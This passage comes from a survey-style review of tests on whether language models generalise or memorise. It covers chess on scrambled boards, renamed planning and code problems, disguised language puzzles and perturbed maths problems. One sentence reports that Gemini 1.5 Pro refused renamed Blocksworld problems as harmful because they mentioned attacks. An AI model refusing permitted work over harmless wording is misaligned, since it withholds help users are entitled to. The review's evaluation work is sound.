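with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1,000. If White is 0.3 pawns ahead and plays a move that leaves White 1.2 pawns behind, the loss is 150. Pleiss and colleagues treat a loss below 10 as practically equal to the program's own choice, and a loss far above 100 as a blunder.

An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000, so the average loss reflects both bad legal moves and illegal ones. Pleiss and colleagues therefore also report the illegal-move rate, the share of positions for which a model gave no legal move. This rate includes answers from which they could not extract a move.

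To measure how far a model depends on familiar positions, they divide one average by another:

R = average loss on randomly placed boards / average loss on openings.

A model that played equally well on both would have a ratio of 1.

### What the models scored

Pleiss and colleagues tested GPT-5 in September and October 2025, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Newer models have superseded all three. GPT-5 ran at two reasoning settings, which differ in how much reasoning it writes before answering, and the other two models ran at their lowest. The table shows the average centipawn loss, with the illegal-move rate in brackets.

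| Model | Openings | Random play | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 55.5 (3.0%) | 440.8 (21.0%) | 838.0 (65.0%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9.3 (0%) | 69.5 (0%) | 286.8 (12.4%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 (0.2%) | 207.2 (8.2%) | 728.6 (51.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.8 (2.2%) | 434.1 (17.0%) | 829.7 (72.0%) |

The figures for GPT-5 come from moves written as two squares, such as e2e4, and those for the other models come from standard chess notation. On the random-play boards, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave illegal moves 21% of the time in two-square notation and about 29% in standard notation, so some of its errors may have been notation mistakes.

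Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. Even when Pleiss and colleagues excluded illegal moves, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning played no better on boards with randomly placed pieces than a program that picks legal moves at random. With moderate reasoning, it still lost almost three pawns' worth of value per move on these boards.

Pleiss and colleagues also tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and found slow progress on boards with randomly placed pieces. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by 70% on openings but by only 6% on random boards. They suggest that newer models improve mainly by recalling more. But GPT-5's loss on random boards fell by 65% when it used moderate instead of minimal reasoning.

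They are sceptical about this gain too, because it made the ratio R worse. In standard notation, R rose from about 16 with minimal reasoning to about 25 with moderate reasoning. They take this as a sign that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorization. The ratio is a poor guide here because it divides by a very small number. Gemini's ratio is 52 and Claude's is 24, although Gemini did better on all three sets. In absolute terms, reasoning helped GPT-5 most on randomly placed boards, where it cut illegal moves by about four fifths. Better recall can hardly explain that, since those boards had so little in common with anything in training.

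### The effect of checks

Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence. Good moves may be harder to find in an unfamiliar position, but the rules are the same, so a solver that has learned them should still be able to apply them.

However, the rules restrict some boards more than others, because a player in check must capture the checking piece, block its path or move the king. The side to move was in check in 2 of the 500 openings (0.4%), 17 of the random-play positions (3.4%) and 270 of the randomly placed boards (54.0%). This imbalance arose because the program that placed the pieces ruled out checks only against the side that had just moved. A model that could not recognise a check could still have played legal moves in almost every opening.

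With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 gave illegal moves on 21.9% of the randomly placed boards with a check (about 59 of 270) and on 0.9% of those without one (about 2 of 230). Together that is about 61 of 500 boards, or 12.2%, close to the 12.4% in the table. About 97% of these illegal moves were on boards with a check. If checks had been as rare on these boards as in the openings, GPT-5's illegal-move rate would have been about 1%.

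Checks account for a smaller share of the other models' illegal moves on these boards, as little as 57%. When there was no check, GPT-4o gave illegal moves on 51.7% of randomly placed boards, compared with 32.7% of random-play boards. Weaker models therefore followed the rules less reliably on unfamiliar boards even when no king was under attack.

With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves on the random-play boards, including the 17 with a check, so it could handle checks in at least some positions. If it had been as likely to fail there as on the randomly placed boards, the probability of 17 legal answers would have been 0.781¹⁷, or about 1.5%. Something about the randomly placed boards made checks harder to handle, possibly their unfamiliarity. But these boards are also more open, so a check can come from farther away and the king may have fewer ways out.

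To separate these explanations, a tester would need familiar and unfamiliar boards with the same number of checks, checking pieces at similar distances, and the same number of legal replies. Pleiss and colleagues propose doing part of this with rare positions that could arise in a game, matched to the others on material and number of legal moves.

### Other differences between the sets

Claude's illegal-move rate of 72% depends heavily on a limit on answer length. Pleiss and colleagues asked for only a move and up to three sentences, and they capped answers at 1,024 tokens, the short strings of characters in which language models process text. But Claude often began by reasoning at length, and 200 of its 500 answers on boards with randomly placed pieces reached the cap. Without those answers, its illegal-move rate was 54.3%, so about 197 of the 360 answers counted as illegal moves were cut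 off before giving a legal move.

Pleiss and colleagues count these answers as failures because Claude ignored the required format. That is reasonable for a test of following instructions, but such failures are weak evidence about whether Claude knows the rules of chess. The lower figure isn't a reliable estimate either, since Claude may have written most about the boards it found hardest. Even so, 54.3% is far above its 2.2% on openings, so the limit cannot explain the whole increase.

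The text format may also make unfamiliar boards harder to read. The models received each board in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), which lists the pieces row by row and uses digits for runs of empty squares. Black's back row at the start of a game is "rnbqkbnr", which appears in many documents and which a model may process as a few familiar tokens. A row such as "2q1N1p1" is more likely to break into single characters. To place its pawn on the seventh column, the model must add up the digits before it and count each letter as one square. This counting is an auxiliary demand, meaning a skill the test requires but isn't meant to measure.

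Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that it supports their conclusion, because a robust reasoner should be able to fall back on reading character by character. That stretches the conclusion too far, because a solver that misreads the board and then plays a move that would be legal on the misread board has made a reading error, not a failure to apply the rules. Pleiss and colleagues did not try any other way of presenting the board, so nobody knows how much of the drop comes from reading.

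Good moves are also harder to find on the randomly placed boards. In the openings, each side has nearly all its pieces, worth about 39 pawns, and most sensible moves keep the game level. The randomly placed boards have about 24 or 25 pawns' worth of pieces per side, and one side often has more than the other.

Leela Chess Zero, a very strong neural-network chess program, gives some idea of how much the sets differ in difficulty. With two seconds per position, its average loss ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns across the three sets. The lower figure probably belongs to the openings and the higher one to the randomly placed boards. If so, its ratio is about 14, close to the 16 of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Leela learned by playing against itself, so missing patterns may explain part of its drop, but such a similar ratio in a much stronger player suggests that R largely reflects the difficulty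 of the boards.

Leela made no illegal moves, but this is not a useful comparison because chess programs of this kind normally get their legal moves from separate software, as Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) note in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*.

People would have been a better comparison, but none took the test. Pleiss and colleagues expect human players to slow down on strange boards but not to break the rules more often. They cite Reingold and Sheridan's players, who hardly ever erred when letters replaced the usual symbols. But those players searched small boards they could see. Nobody has tested how often club players would overlook a check when reading a board of randomly placed pieces from a line of text.

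### Newer language models

No one appears to have published a similar test of the models released in late 2026. Results from ordinary chess suggest that the scores above are out of date, at least as measures of playing strength.

In *ChessArena* (2025), Liu, He and colleagues had 13 language models play more than 800 games. None could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players, and most needed a list of the legal moves to play effectively. The best models had less trouble with the rules. Given a board from one of these games and a square on it, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 identified the piece there and listed all its legal moves almost perfectly.

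A year later, general models were much stronger. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, estimate a rating of 2,071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2,201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimate 2,697 for their own model, QUEEN, which connects a chess network to a small language model. The median grandmaster on the chess website Lichess is rated 2,730 in fast games. These ratings measure strength in normal chess, which is full of familiar structure, so they don't measure how much of the improvement would remain on a board with randomly placed pieces.

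Whole games against other models have the same limitation. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had leading models of February 2026 play 40 games against each opponent without being given a list of legal moves. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in four attempts. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash came first by a wide margin, and the three Claude 4.5 models came last.

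Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that the complexity of such games rules out rote memorization. That holds for whole games, but a model can still rely on smaller patterns that recur across games, as Chase and Simon's master did. The models were roughly even in the early moves, and the gaps between them grew in the middle game. This would be expected if they all knew the common openings and differed mainly in how well they played afterwards, although small advantages adding up over a game could also produce it.

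### Chess networks with known training data

Researchers who train their own model can know what data it was trained on. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish's evaluations of positions from 10 million Lichess games to train transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Their largest network had 270 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and reached a rating of 2,895 against people without searching ahead.

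The researchers tested a chess model on puzzle positions, only 1.33% of which had appeared in its training data, and concluded that memorization cannot explain its performance. The low overlap rules out memorization of whole positions as the explanation, but the model could still be relying on smaller patterns it memorized.

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network would cope without its usual openings by having their smallest one, with 9 million parameters, play Chess960, a variant that randomly shuffles the starting order of the pieces on each side's back row. The network's rating against other programs was 2,054 in standard chess and 1,539 in Chess960. On a single rating scale, a player 515 points weaker would score only about 5% against the stronger one, but Lichess rates the variants separately, so the two ratings are not strictly comparable.

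*Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) shows that the measured effect of unfamiliar starting positions can depend on the opponents. Its network had similar Lichess ratings in standard chess (1,550) and Chess960 (1,571), but in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it dropped from third place in standard chess to fifth in Chess960. The paper suggests that the network's Lichess opponents, many of them people, also couldn't use their memorized openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for a move in the same way from any starting position. A rating compares a player with its opponents, so it can stay the same when both sides lose familiar structure.

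### A network that never saw three queens

Mészáros and colleagues' main experiment tested whether a network can follow the rules on a kind of board absent from its training data. They used Ruoss and colleagues' data but first removed every board with more pieces of one type than a game starts with, such as three white queens, and every board with two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such boards can arise in normal chess when a pawn reaches the far end and becomes another piece, but they made up only about 0.4% of the data.

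They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's best move. The model could output illegal moves. The table shows how often its moves were legal and how often they matched Stockfish's first choice.

| Type of board | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles of the kind kept in training | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the excluded kind | 99.6% | 67.7% |
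| Game positions of the kind kept in training | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Extreme boards with up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The two sets of puzzles make the fairest comparison because they come from the same collection, have solutions of similar length and usually allow only one good move. The network's agreement with Stockfish was 2.8 percentage points lower on the excluded kind. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, that difference could easily be due to chance. The larger drops in the lower rows are harder to interpret. In a starting position, for example, many moves are about equally good, so a sound move often differs from the one Stockfish ranks first.

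The network made only four illegal moves on the excluded puzzles, each time trying to move a pinned piece, one that cannot move without exposing its own king to attack. There were 342 cases with a pinned piece, so it usually handled pins correctly. GPT-5 also made most of its errors when an attack on the king limited the legal moves. Checking whether a move leaves the king under attack may require considering pieces anywhere on the board, whereas checking whether a knight can jump to a square requires looking only at that square and the one the knight is on.

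This also affects how to read the network's 90.2% on the extreme boards, where White has a king, two to four rooks and 3 to 15 knights, Black has only a king, and it is always White's turn. A lone king cannot give check or pin anything, so these boards don't test the rules that caused most of the trouble elsewhere. GPT-5 scored a similar 87.6% with moderate reasoning on boards with randomly placed pieces, but it had to deal with checks on more than half of them.

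Move quality fell sharply on the extreme boards, where the network's move was among Stockfish's ten best only 13.8% of the time. With nine knights and three rooks, White has roughly 80 legal moves, so a random choice would be in the top ten about 12.5% of the time. Judging the network by Stockfish's top ten may be too harsh, since White is so far ahead that dozens of moves probably win. Centipawn loss would have shown whether the network was losing its advantage or just winning in a different way.

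Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the network learned rules it can apply to new combinations of pieces. The results support this within limits. A puzzle with a third queen still has ordinary pawn chains, castled kings and tactics that appeared millions of times in the training data. Removing a type of board from the training data guarantees that the combination is new but leaves most of the smaller patterns familiar. The randomly placed boards of Pleiss and colleagues remove much more structure, though nobody can say exactly how much of that structure was in their models' training data.

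### A small pattern learner at the top of a puzzle test

High scores on new puzzles do not require a general understanding of chess. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a transformer with only 25 million parameters, on just positions and their best moves. KinGPT cannot hold a conversation or explain a move.

Tang gave KinGPT 100 puzzles on each of 20 themes, such as forks, pins and checkmate in two moves. KinGPT found the correct first move 70.3% of the time. C1-4B, a language model that writes out its reasoning and has 160 times as many parameters, had scored 53.6% on a different sample of puzzles with the same themes.

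KinGPT was trained on more than 13 million positions from the Lichess puzzle database and tested on different positions from the same database. Tang concludes that pattern matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained language models. KinGPT's results show that a model can score high on puzzles without language or written reasoning, but they don't show how C1-4B found its answers. Tang also did not test KinGPT on scrambled positions, which would have shown more directly how much it depends on familiar patterns.

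Tang also trained a version of KinGPT only on positions from games that Stockfish had played against weaker versions of itself. On a set of checkmate puzzles, this version found the best move 2.2% of the time and a legal move 28.3% of the time. The version trained only on puzzles found the best move 81.7% of the time and a legal move 98.5% of the time. Tang takes this as evidence that the kind of position in the training data largely determines whether a model can play legal moves.

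The amount of training data is at least as likely an explanation. The version that failed was trained on 54,681 positions, about 1/240 as many as the other. Its training was long enough to repeat them several thousand times, which makes a network more likely to memorize individual boards. A fair comparison would use the same number of positions from games as from puzzles.

### What control over training data buys

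Tang's experiment could be repaired because the two versions of KinGPT share a design and anyone can retrain them on different data. Pleiss and colleagues cannot retrain a commercial model. They describe their study as observational because their sets of positions differ in material, openness and number of checks as well as in familiarity, and they note that a true experiment would have to change the models' training data.

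A researcher with that control can be sure that training included no boards of a particular type, instead of inferring it from a database of games. The researcher can also make sure the network has mastered the familiar version before testing it on the unfamiliar one. Mészáros and colleagues' network made no illegal moves on either familiar set, so its errors on the other boards cannot come from a general weakness with the rules.

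The greatest benefit is that the test can stay the same. Suppose a researcher trains one network on all the available boards and an identical network on the same number of boards, none with a third queen, then gives both the same positions with three queens. Any extra difficulty in reading those boards or finding a good move affects both networks, so the gap between their scores measures the effect of the missing experience. Chase and Simon's comparison of a master with a beginner followed the same logic, but their players differed in much more than the positions they had seen.

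The result applies only to networks small enough to train twice. A large language model is trained on books and forum posts about chess as well as game records, and it can write thousands of words of reasoning before it chooses a move. At the moderate setting, GPT-5 wrote an average of about 17,000 tokens for each board with randomly placed pieces. Mészáros and colleagues' network answers at once, so its results cannot show whether longer reasoning would make up for missing patterns.

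## Same problem, unfamiliar surface

A tester who cannot control what a model saw in training can still use task-preserving transformations, which change how a problem looks but not the problem itself. Each changed version can be compared with its original. The three sets of chess positions used by Pleiss and colleagues were not paired in this way.

The table lists the main changes of this kind. All of them leave some familiar structure behind.

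| Change | What it removes | What it keeps | What may still be familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming objects and actions in a planning problem | Links to everyday knowledge | The rules, the start, the goal and every valid plan | The shape of the rules, which can give away a well-known puzzle |
| Renaming the parts of a program | Names that hint at a purpose | Everything the program does | The layout of well-known functions |
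| Disguising the words of a language puzzle | Recognisable words of a real language | The grammar and the translations | Grammatical patterns that many languages share |
| New names and numbers in a maths problem | The remembered answer | The steps of the solution | The story and the order of the steps |
| Paraphrasing | The exact wording | The meaning | The numbers, the story and the answer |
| Reordering | The usual sequence of facts or goals | Every fact and goal | Every individual sentence |

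### Renaming a planning problem

In a planning problem, a solver is given a starting situation, a goal and a set of allowed actions, and must find a sequence of those actions that reaches the goal. In Blocksworld, a standard example, a hand moves blocks between stacks on a table, one at a time. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, turned hundreds of these problems into a test for language models. The researchers suspected that models could handle everyday planning tasks by drawing on their training text, so they added versions that replace the names of objects, relations and actions with misleading English words or random strings.

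Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, print one small problem in all three forms. A blue block stands on an orange one, and the solver has to reverse them. (Two other blocks on the table play no part. The table here gives only the first four characters of each random string.)

| | Plain | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Blue is on orange | Object b craves object c | b6e9 object 1, object 2 |
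| Goal | Orange is on blue | Object c craves object b | b6e9 object 2, object 1 |
| Step 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c | wio5 object 1, object 2 |
| Step 2 | Put down blue | Succumb b | kip9 object 1 |
| Step 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c | u64y object 2 |
| Step 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b | j4gv object 2, object 1 |

The names in the rules change too. In the plain version, the hand can pick up a block only if the block is on the table, nothing is on top of it and the hand is empty. In the misleading version, the solver can "attack" an object only if "planet" and "province" are true of it and there is "harmony". Anyone who follows these rules carefully can solve the problem without realising it is about blocks.

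The language models of 2023 and 2024 solved very few of the problems with misleading words. On 600 problems with three to five blocks, GPT-4 solved 34.3% in plain wording and 4.3% with misleading words, given one worked example both times. Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the plain problems without an example, but no ordinary language model reached 5% on the misleading ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar drop for o1-preview, from 94% to 52%, on another kind of planning problem with more possible actions at each step.

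A conventional planning program, Fast Downward, solved all 600 problems in every version, which confirms that renaming preserves the task. This doesn't show that the versions are equally hard for a language model, because the program treats every name as an arbitrary label and so isn't affected by renaming.

Valmeekam and colleagues tried to separate the two by giving GPT-4 a complete key, which explained, for instance, that "harmony" means an empty hand. GPT-4 could translate between the two wordings and solve about a third of the plain problems, so it should have solved close to a third of these as well, but it solved only 10%. The unfamiliar words alone therefore can't explain the failure. GPT-4 seems to have had trouble combining translation with planning, which is a weakness in abstract competence, though a narrower one than being unable to plan.

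Misleading words also carry associations. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the renamed problems, stating that answering would be harmful, presumably because the problems repeatedly mentioned attacks and pain. Random strings avoid this difficulty, and they also guard against the possibility that the published misleading version was in the models' training data. But Valmeekam and colleagues changed the prompt format along with the names, so o1-preview's further drop from 52.8% to 37.3% has more than one possible cause.

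### The gap in planning narrows

By 2026, the best model had almost closed this gap. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains (types of planning problem), including Blocksworld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and lift scheduling. Many problems were far larger than those in PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and a program checked every plan. In the renamed version, random strings replaced all the names.

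The table shows how many of the 360 problems each solver completed. Scorpion Maidu, which won a category of the 2023 International Planning Competition, was the strongest of three conventional planners.

| Solver | Plain | Renamed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
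| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems after renaming, and in one domain, delivery-vehicle routing, it solved four more. With a single attempt per problem, a difference of a few problems may be luck. In Blocksworld, where renaming had once cut models' scores to almost nothing, Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 of the 45 renamed problems, against 29 for the best planner. GPT-5's loss of 53 problems and DeepSeek-R1's loss of 64 are too large to be luck, so some leading models still did worse after renaming. Newer models have since replaced all the models in the table.

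DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are useful to compare because they solved almost the same number of plain problems. After the renaming, DeepSeek-R1 solved 64 fewer and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19 fewer. If random strings make the problems harder by the same amount for both models, that extra difficulty cancels out, as it does when a chess master is compared with a beginner. The remaining difference suggests that DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the meanings of the names, but it could also be worse at keeping track of long meaningless strings.

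The strongest model's performance dropped the least here, whereas in chess the strongest players' performance drops the most when the pieces are shuffled. Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning advantage over its predecessors does not seem to depend much on what things are called.

Success on a renamed problem may still depend on other familiar structure. Gemini models display their reasoning, which showed Corrêa and colleagues that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a domain from the shape of its rules. For instance, it identified a renamed problem about pushing things around a grid as Sokoban. It consistently recognised four of the eight domains and never recognised the other four. The removal premise fails for the four domains it recognised, because renaming left enough structure to identify them.

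However, recognising a domain does not appear to have protected Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. Its total fell by seven both in the domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in those it didn't (from 141 to 134). If the model had relied on recognising a puzzle and recalling how to solve it, its score should have fallen more in the domains it didn't recognise. The comparison is rough because the domains differ in other ways, but it counts against the idea that the model was mostly remembering.

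Gemini 3.1 Pro did write much more reasoning on renamed problems, and it sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may explain some of its failures. o1-preview had also taken longer on renamed problems, averaging 40 seconds on plain problems, 83 on those with misleading words and 111 on those with random strings. The chess experts who searched boards marked with letters instead of symbols were also slower but no less accurate.

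### Renaming the parts of a program

Renaming hurt performance much more in a test on computer code, at least for models released up to the spring of 2025. He, Yang and colleagues (2025) built TF-Bench from 188 functions in the standard library of the programming language Haskell, and described it in *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*. The task is type inference, which means working out what kinds of value a function takes and returns. The prompt gives the types of all the other functions involved, so a solver can deduce the answer without knowing the library.

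Suppose "length" takes a list and returns a whole number, and "even" takes a whole number and returns true or false. A function that applies "length" and then "even" must take a list and return true or false. In the renamed version, f1 takes a list and returns a T1, while f2 takes a T1 and returns a T2. The solver must use the same deduction to conclude that the combined function takes a list and returns a T2, but the names no longer make the result easier to guess.

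He and colleagues compiled every renamed task to make sure it was still a valid program. They also used a formal proof to compare each answer with the correct one, so a model was not penalized for choosing different letters for its type variables, the placeholders that stand for any type.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest on the renamed tasks, at 55.9%, down from 90.4% on the originals. OpenAI's o3 fell from 81.9% to 52.7%, and o3-mini from 90.4% to 48.4%. All 15 models in the main comparison lost more than a third of their score. The reasoning models of early 2025 had not narrowed this gap, though newer models may have, as they did in planning.

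In a further experiment that helps explain the drop, He and colleagues replaced one sort of name at a time for three models from 2024. Replacing the names of types, such as "Bool" for true-or-false values, lowered scores most, followed by replacing the names of functions. Replacing type variables made much less difference. These are usually single letters such as a and b even in ordinary Haskell, so they carry no meaning to lose. If the models had trouble with any unusual label, this change should have lowered their scores too.

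Written reasoning helped more on the renamed tasks than on the originals. When Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before answering, it gained 5.3 percentage points on the original tasks and 20.7 on the renamed ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 2.7 and 9.0 points. He and colleagues divide the second gain by the first and treat a high ratio as a sign of real reasoning. The ratio exaggerates the difference, because a model that already scores 88% on the originals has little room to improve there. But the absolute gains were also larger on the renamed tasks, just as GPT-5's gains were larger on boards of randomly placed chess pieces.

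Extra training on code sometimes increased the dependence on names. Codestral, a Mistral model trained further on code, scored 2.1 points higher than the original on the ordinary tasks but 8.5 points lower on the renamed ones. But code training greatly improved the largest DeepSeek model on both versions. A large Qwen2 model trained further on mathematics gained 7.5 points on the ordinary tasks and 11.7 on the renamed ones.

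The renamed tasks still have some familiar structure. Standard library functions have short definitions that textbooks and tutorials repeat, and a model might recognise one from its layout alone. But names also help human programmers, as Soloway and Ehrlich found when they broke naming conventions. We should expect even a competent reader to do somewhat worse after renaming, so the equal-difficulty premise is weaker here than one might infer from a compiler's perfect score.

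### Disguising a language

LINGOLY-TOO, a test from 2025, applies the same idea to puzzles from linguistics competitions. In these puzzles, contestants get a few sentences in a language they are unlikely to know, along with translations, and have to work out the grammar. A language model may have been trained on a good deal of text in that language and could answer from prior knowledge. The test therefore disguises the words by swapping letters consistently, under rules that keep the puzzle solvable.

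A puzzle might give the Turkish words "ev" (house), "evler" (houses) and "göz" (eye), and ask for the word for eyes, which is "gözler". If we replace each letter with another, the words become "op", "optok" and "mis". Knowing Turkish no longer helps, but a solver can still see that "-tok" marks the plural and answer "mistok". The task is the same because the same replacements turn "gözler" into "mistok". Marking plurals with an ending is still familiar from many other languages.

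Models scored lower on the disguised puzzles, but researchers dispute how much of the drop comes from lost knowledge and how much from the permuted alphabet. A model's ability to handle altered letters can depend on what it has seen before. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that GPT-4 could decode ROT13, a popular cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, but not rarer shifts, such as two places.

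### New names and numbers in maths problems

In mathematics, the best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths word problems, and turned each into a template with variables for names and numbers. Testers can fill in new values to produce as many versions as they want. "Ann buys 4 boxes of 6 pens and gives away 5" might become "Omar buys 7 boxes of 8 pens and gives away 9". The formula a × b − c gives the correct answer to both problems, 19 and 47.

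Models tended to score lower on the new versions, but whether that drop was real is disputed on statistical grounds. Adding one clause that seemed relevant but wasn't had a much larger effect, cutting accuracy by up to 65%, according to the summary of the result in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026).

Changing the names and numbers in a problem makes a remembered answer useless, but a memorized pattern with slots, such as "boxes times pens, minus the ones given away", still works. A steady score after these changes is therefore evidence that the model isn't recalling answers, but it gives little indication of whether the model memorized the method.

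Changing the numbers in a problem can also lower a model's accuracy. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, changed the numbers in GSM8K problems to forms that are rarer in training data. They used more digits, decimals instead of whole numbers, and binary notation. The accuracy of OLMo 2 13B, a model whose training data is public, fell from 82.0% to 25.6%. Li and colleagues see this as evidence that models rely heavily on memorization.

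Their own results suggest that much of the drop could come from harder arithmetic, which would trip up many people too. When they tested the model on just the equations from the same problems, with no story to understand, its score fell from 89.8% to 39.3%. That is a loss of about 50 points, compared with 56 on the story problems. Binary notation also adds the separate task of converting between number systems. Li and colleagues pool all the variants, so the averages don't show how much each one contributed.

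### Paraphrasing and reordering

A paraphrase changes the words but keeps the meaning. For example, Cox and colleagues reword "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" A model that responds to the meaning should give the same answer to both.

One answer to each wording is not enough to check this, because models often give different answers to the very same question. Cox and colleagues therefore ask for several answers to several wordings and split the variation into two parts:

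total variance = average variance within each wording + variance between the averages of the wordings.

The larger the second part, the more the model's answers depend on wording as well as meaning. Cox and colleagues use this method mainly to judge how confident a model is, but it would suit any scrambling control that relies on rewording.

Earlier models could be very sensitive to such details. Golsefid cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the format moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on a single task. To test more recent models, Golsefid took the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic and changed each in several ways at up to five levels of severity. A language model wrote 5,673 changed versions, of which 4,473 passed automatic checks. For most kinds of change, the level depends on how much of the text actually differs from the original, not on the level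 Golsefid requested.

The table shows each model's percentage score. Scores on changed problems give more weight to tests in which more of the text had changed.

| Model | Unchanged | Paraphrased | Reformatted | With typing errors | With irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.5 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 91.7 | 94.6 | 93.5 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3 | 86.7 | 81.2 | 85.3 | 68.3 |
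| Phi-4 mini | 72.3 | 68.5 | 73.2 | 47.2 | 72.9 |

Paraphrasing lowered each model's score by between 1.5 and 3.8 points. Golsefid counts a model as "collapsed" when its accuracy at some level of severity falls below 80% of its score on the unchanged problems. No model collapsed under paraphrase or reformatting, even at the most severe level. For o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both released in 2025, the gap on school maths had nearly closed for all four kinds of change.

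GPT-4o mini, from 2024, still lost 21 points when irrelevant sentences surrounded the problem, and its score collapsed at the mildest level. Phi-4 mini, a small model that started with a much lower score, was unaffected by the same sentences but did worse when the problem contained typing errors. Each model had a different weakness, so testing only one kind of change would have given a misleading ranking of their robustness. All four models also did badly when the prompt contained conflicting instructions or an impossible premise, but those changes alter what the model has to do.

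Golsefid's results don't show whether the models had memorized these problems. The problems have been public since 2021, and every paraphrase keeps the original numbers, so a model that had memorized an answer could still recall it from the numbers and the story. The severity scale doesn't rule this out, because it measures how many characters changed, and a paraphrase can change most of the text while keeping the most recognisable parts. The next step would be to combine Golsefid's levels with new numbers from the GSM-Symbolic templates.

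Reordering is an even smaller change, since every sentence can stay the same. Golsefid cites a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which shuffling the premises of deductive problems still cut earlier models' accuracy by more than 30%. Golsefid's own test did not include reordering.

In a simple PlanBench test, the model sees a solved Blocksworld problem and then the same problem with its goals listed in a different order. GPT-4 gave a valid plan 76.8% of the time and InstructGPT-3, an older model, 77.8%, compared with 34.3% and 6.8% on new problems. The reordered test was much easier because the models could copy the plan they had just seen, so a high score on it isn't evidence of planning ability. Both models still failed more than a fifth of the time, even though the prompt contained a correct plan.

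### Keeping the sentence and changing the words

A tester can also reverse the control by keeping a familiar surface and destroying the meaning. A high score is then suspicious, because there is no longer a sensible question to answer. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) describe a model that answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The second question is nonsense, but its words are the same parts of speech in the same order.

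To study this under controlled conditions, Shaib and colleagues trained OLMo 2 models of three sizes on thousands of facts, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a book. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The sentences connected two things without specifying how they were related. In one pattern, for example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country.

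They then varied the words and the pattern separately. The table shows how often the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed the fact correctly.

| Wording | Pattern learned for this kind of fact | Pattern learned for another kind |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Nonsense, with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

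Replacing key words with their opposites made no difference to the model's score as long as the pattern fitted the kind of fact. Using the pattern of another kind of fact cut the score by more than half, even when the new sentence made sense. But with nonsense words the score fell to 13%, and the two smaller models scored only 22% and 24%. The Paris example is therefore not typical of these models, because high scores required a fluent sentence as well as the right sequence of parts of speech.

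This is the closest thing in language to a chess template. The fluent sentence is the fixed core, the place name fills a slot, and nonsense words break up the core.

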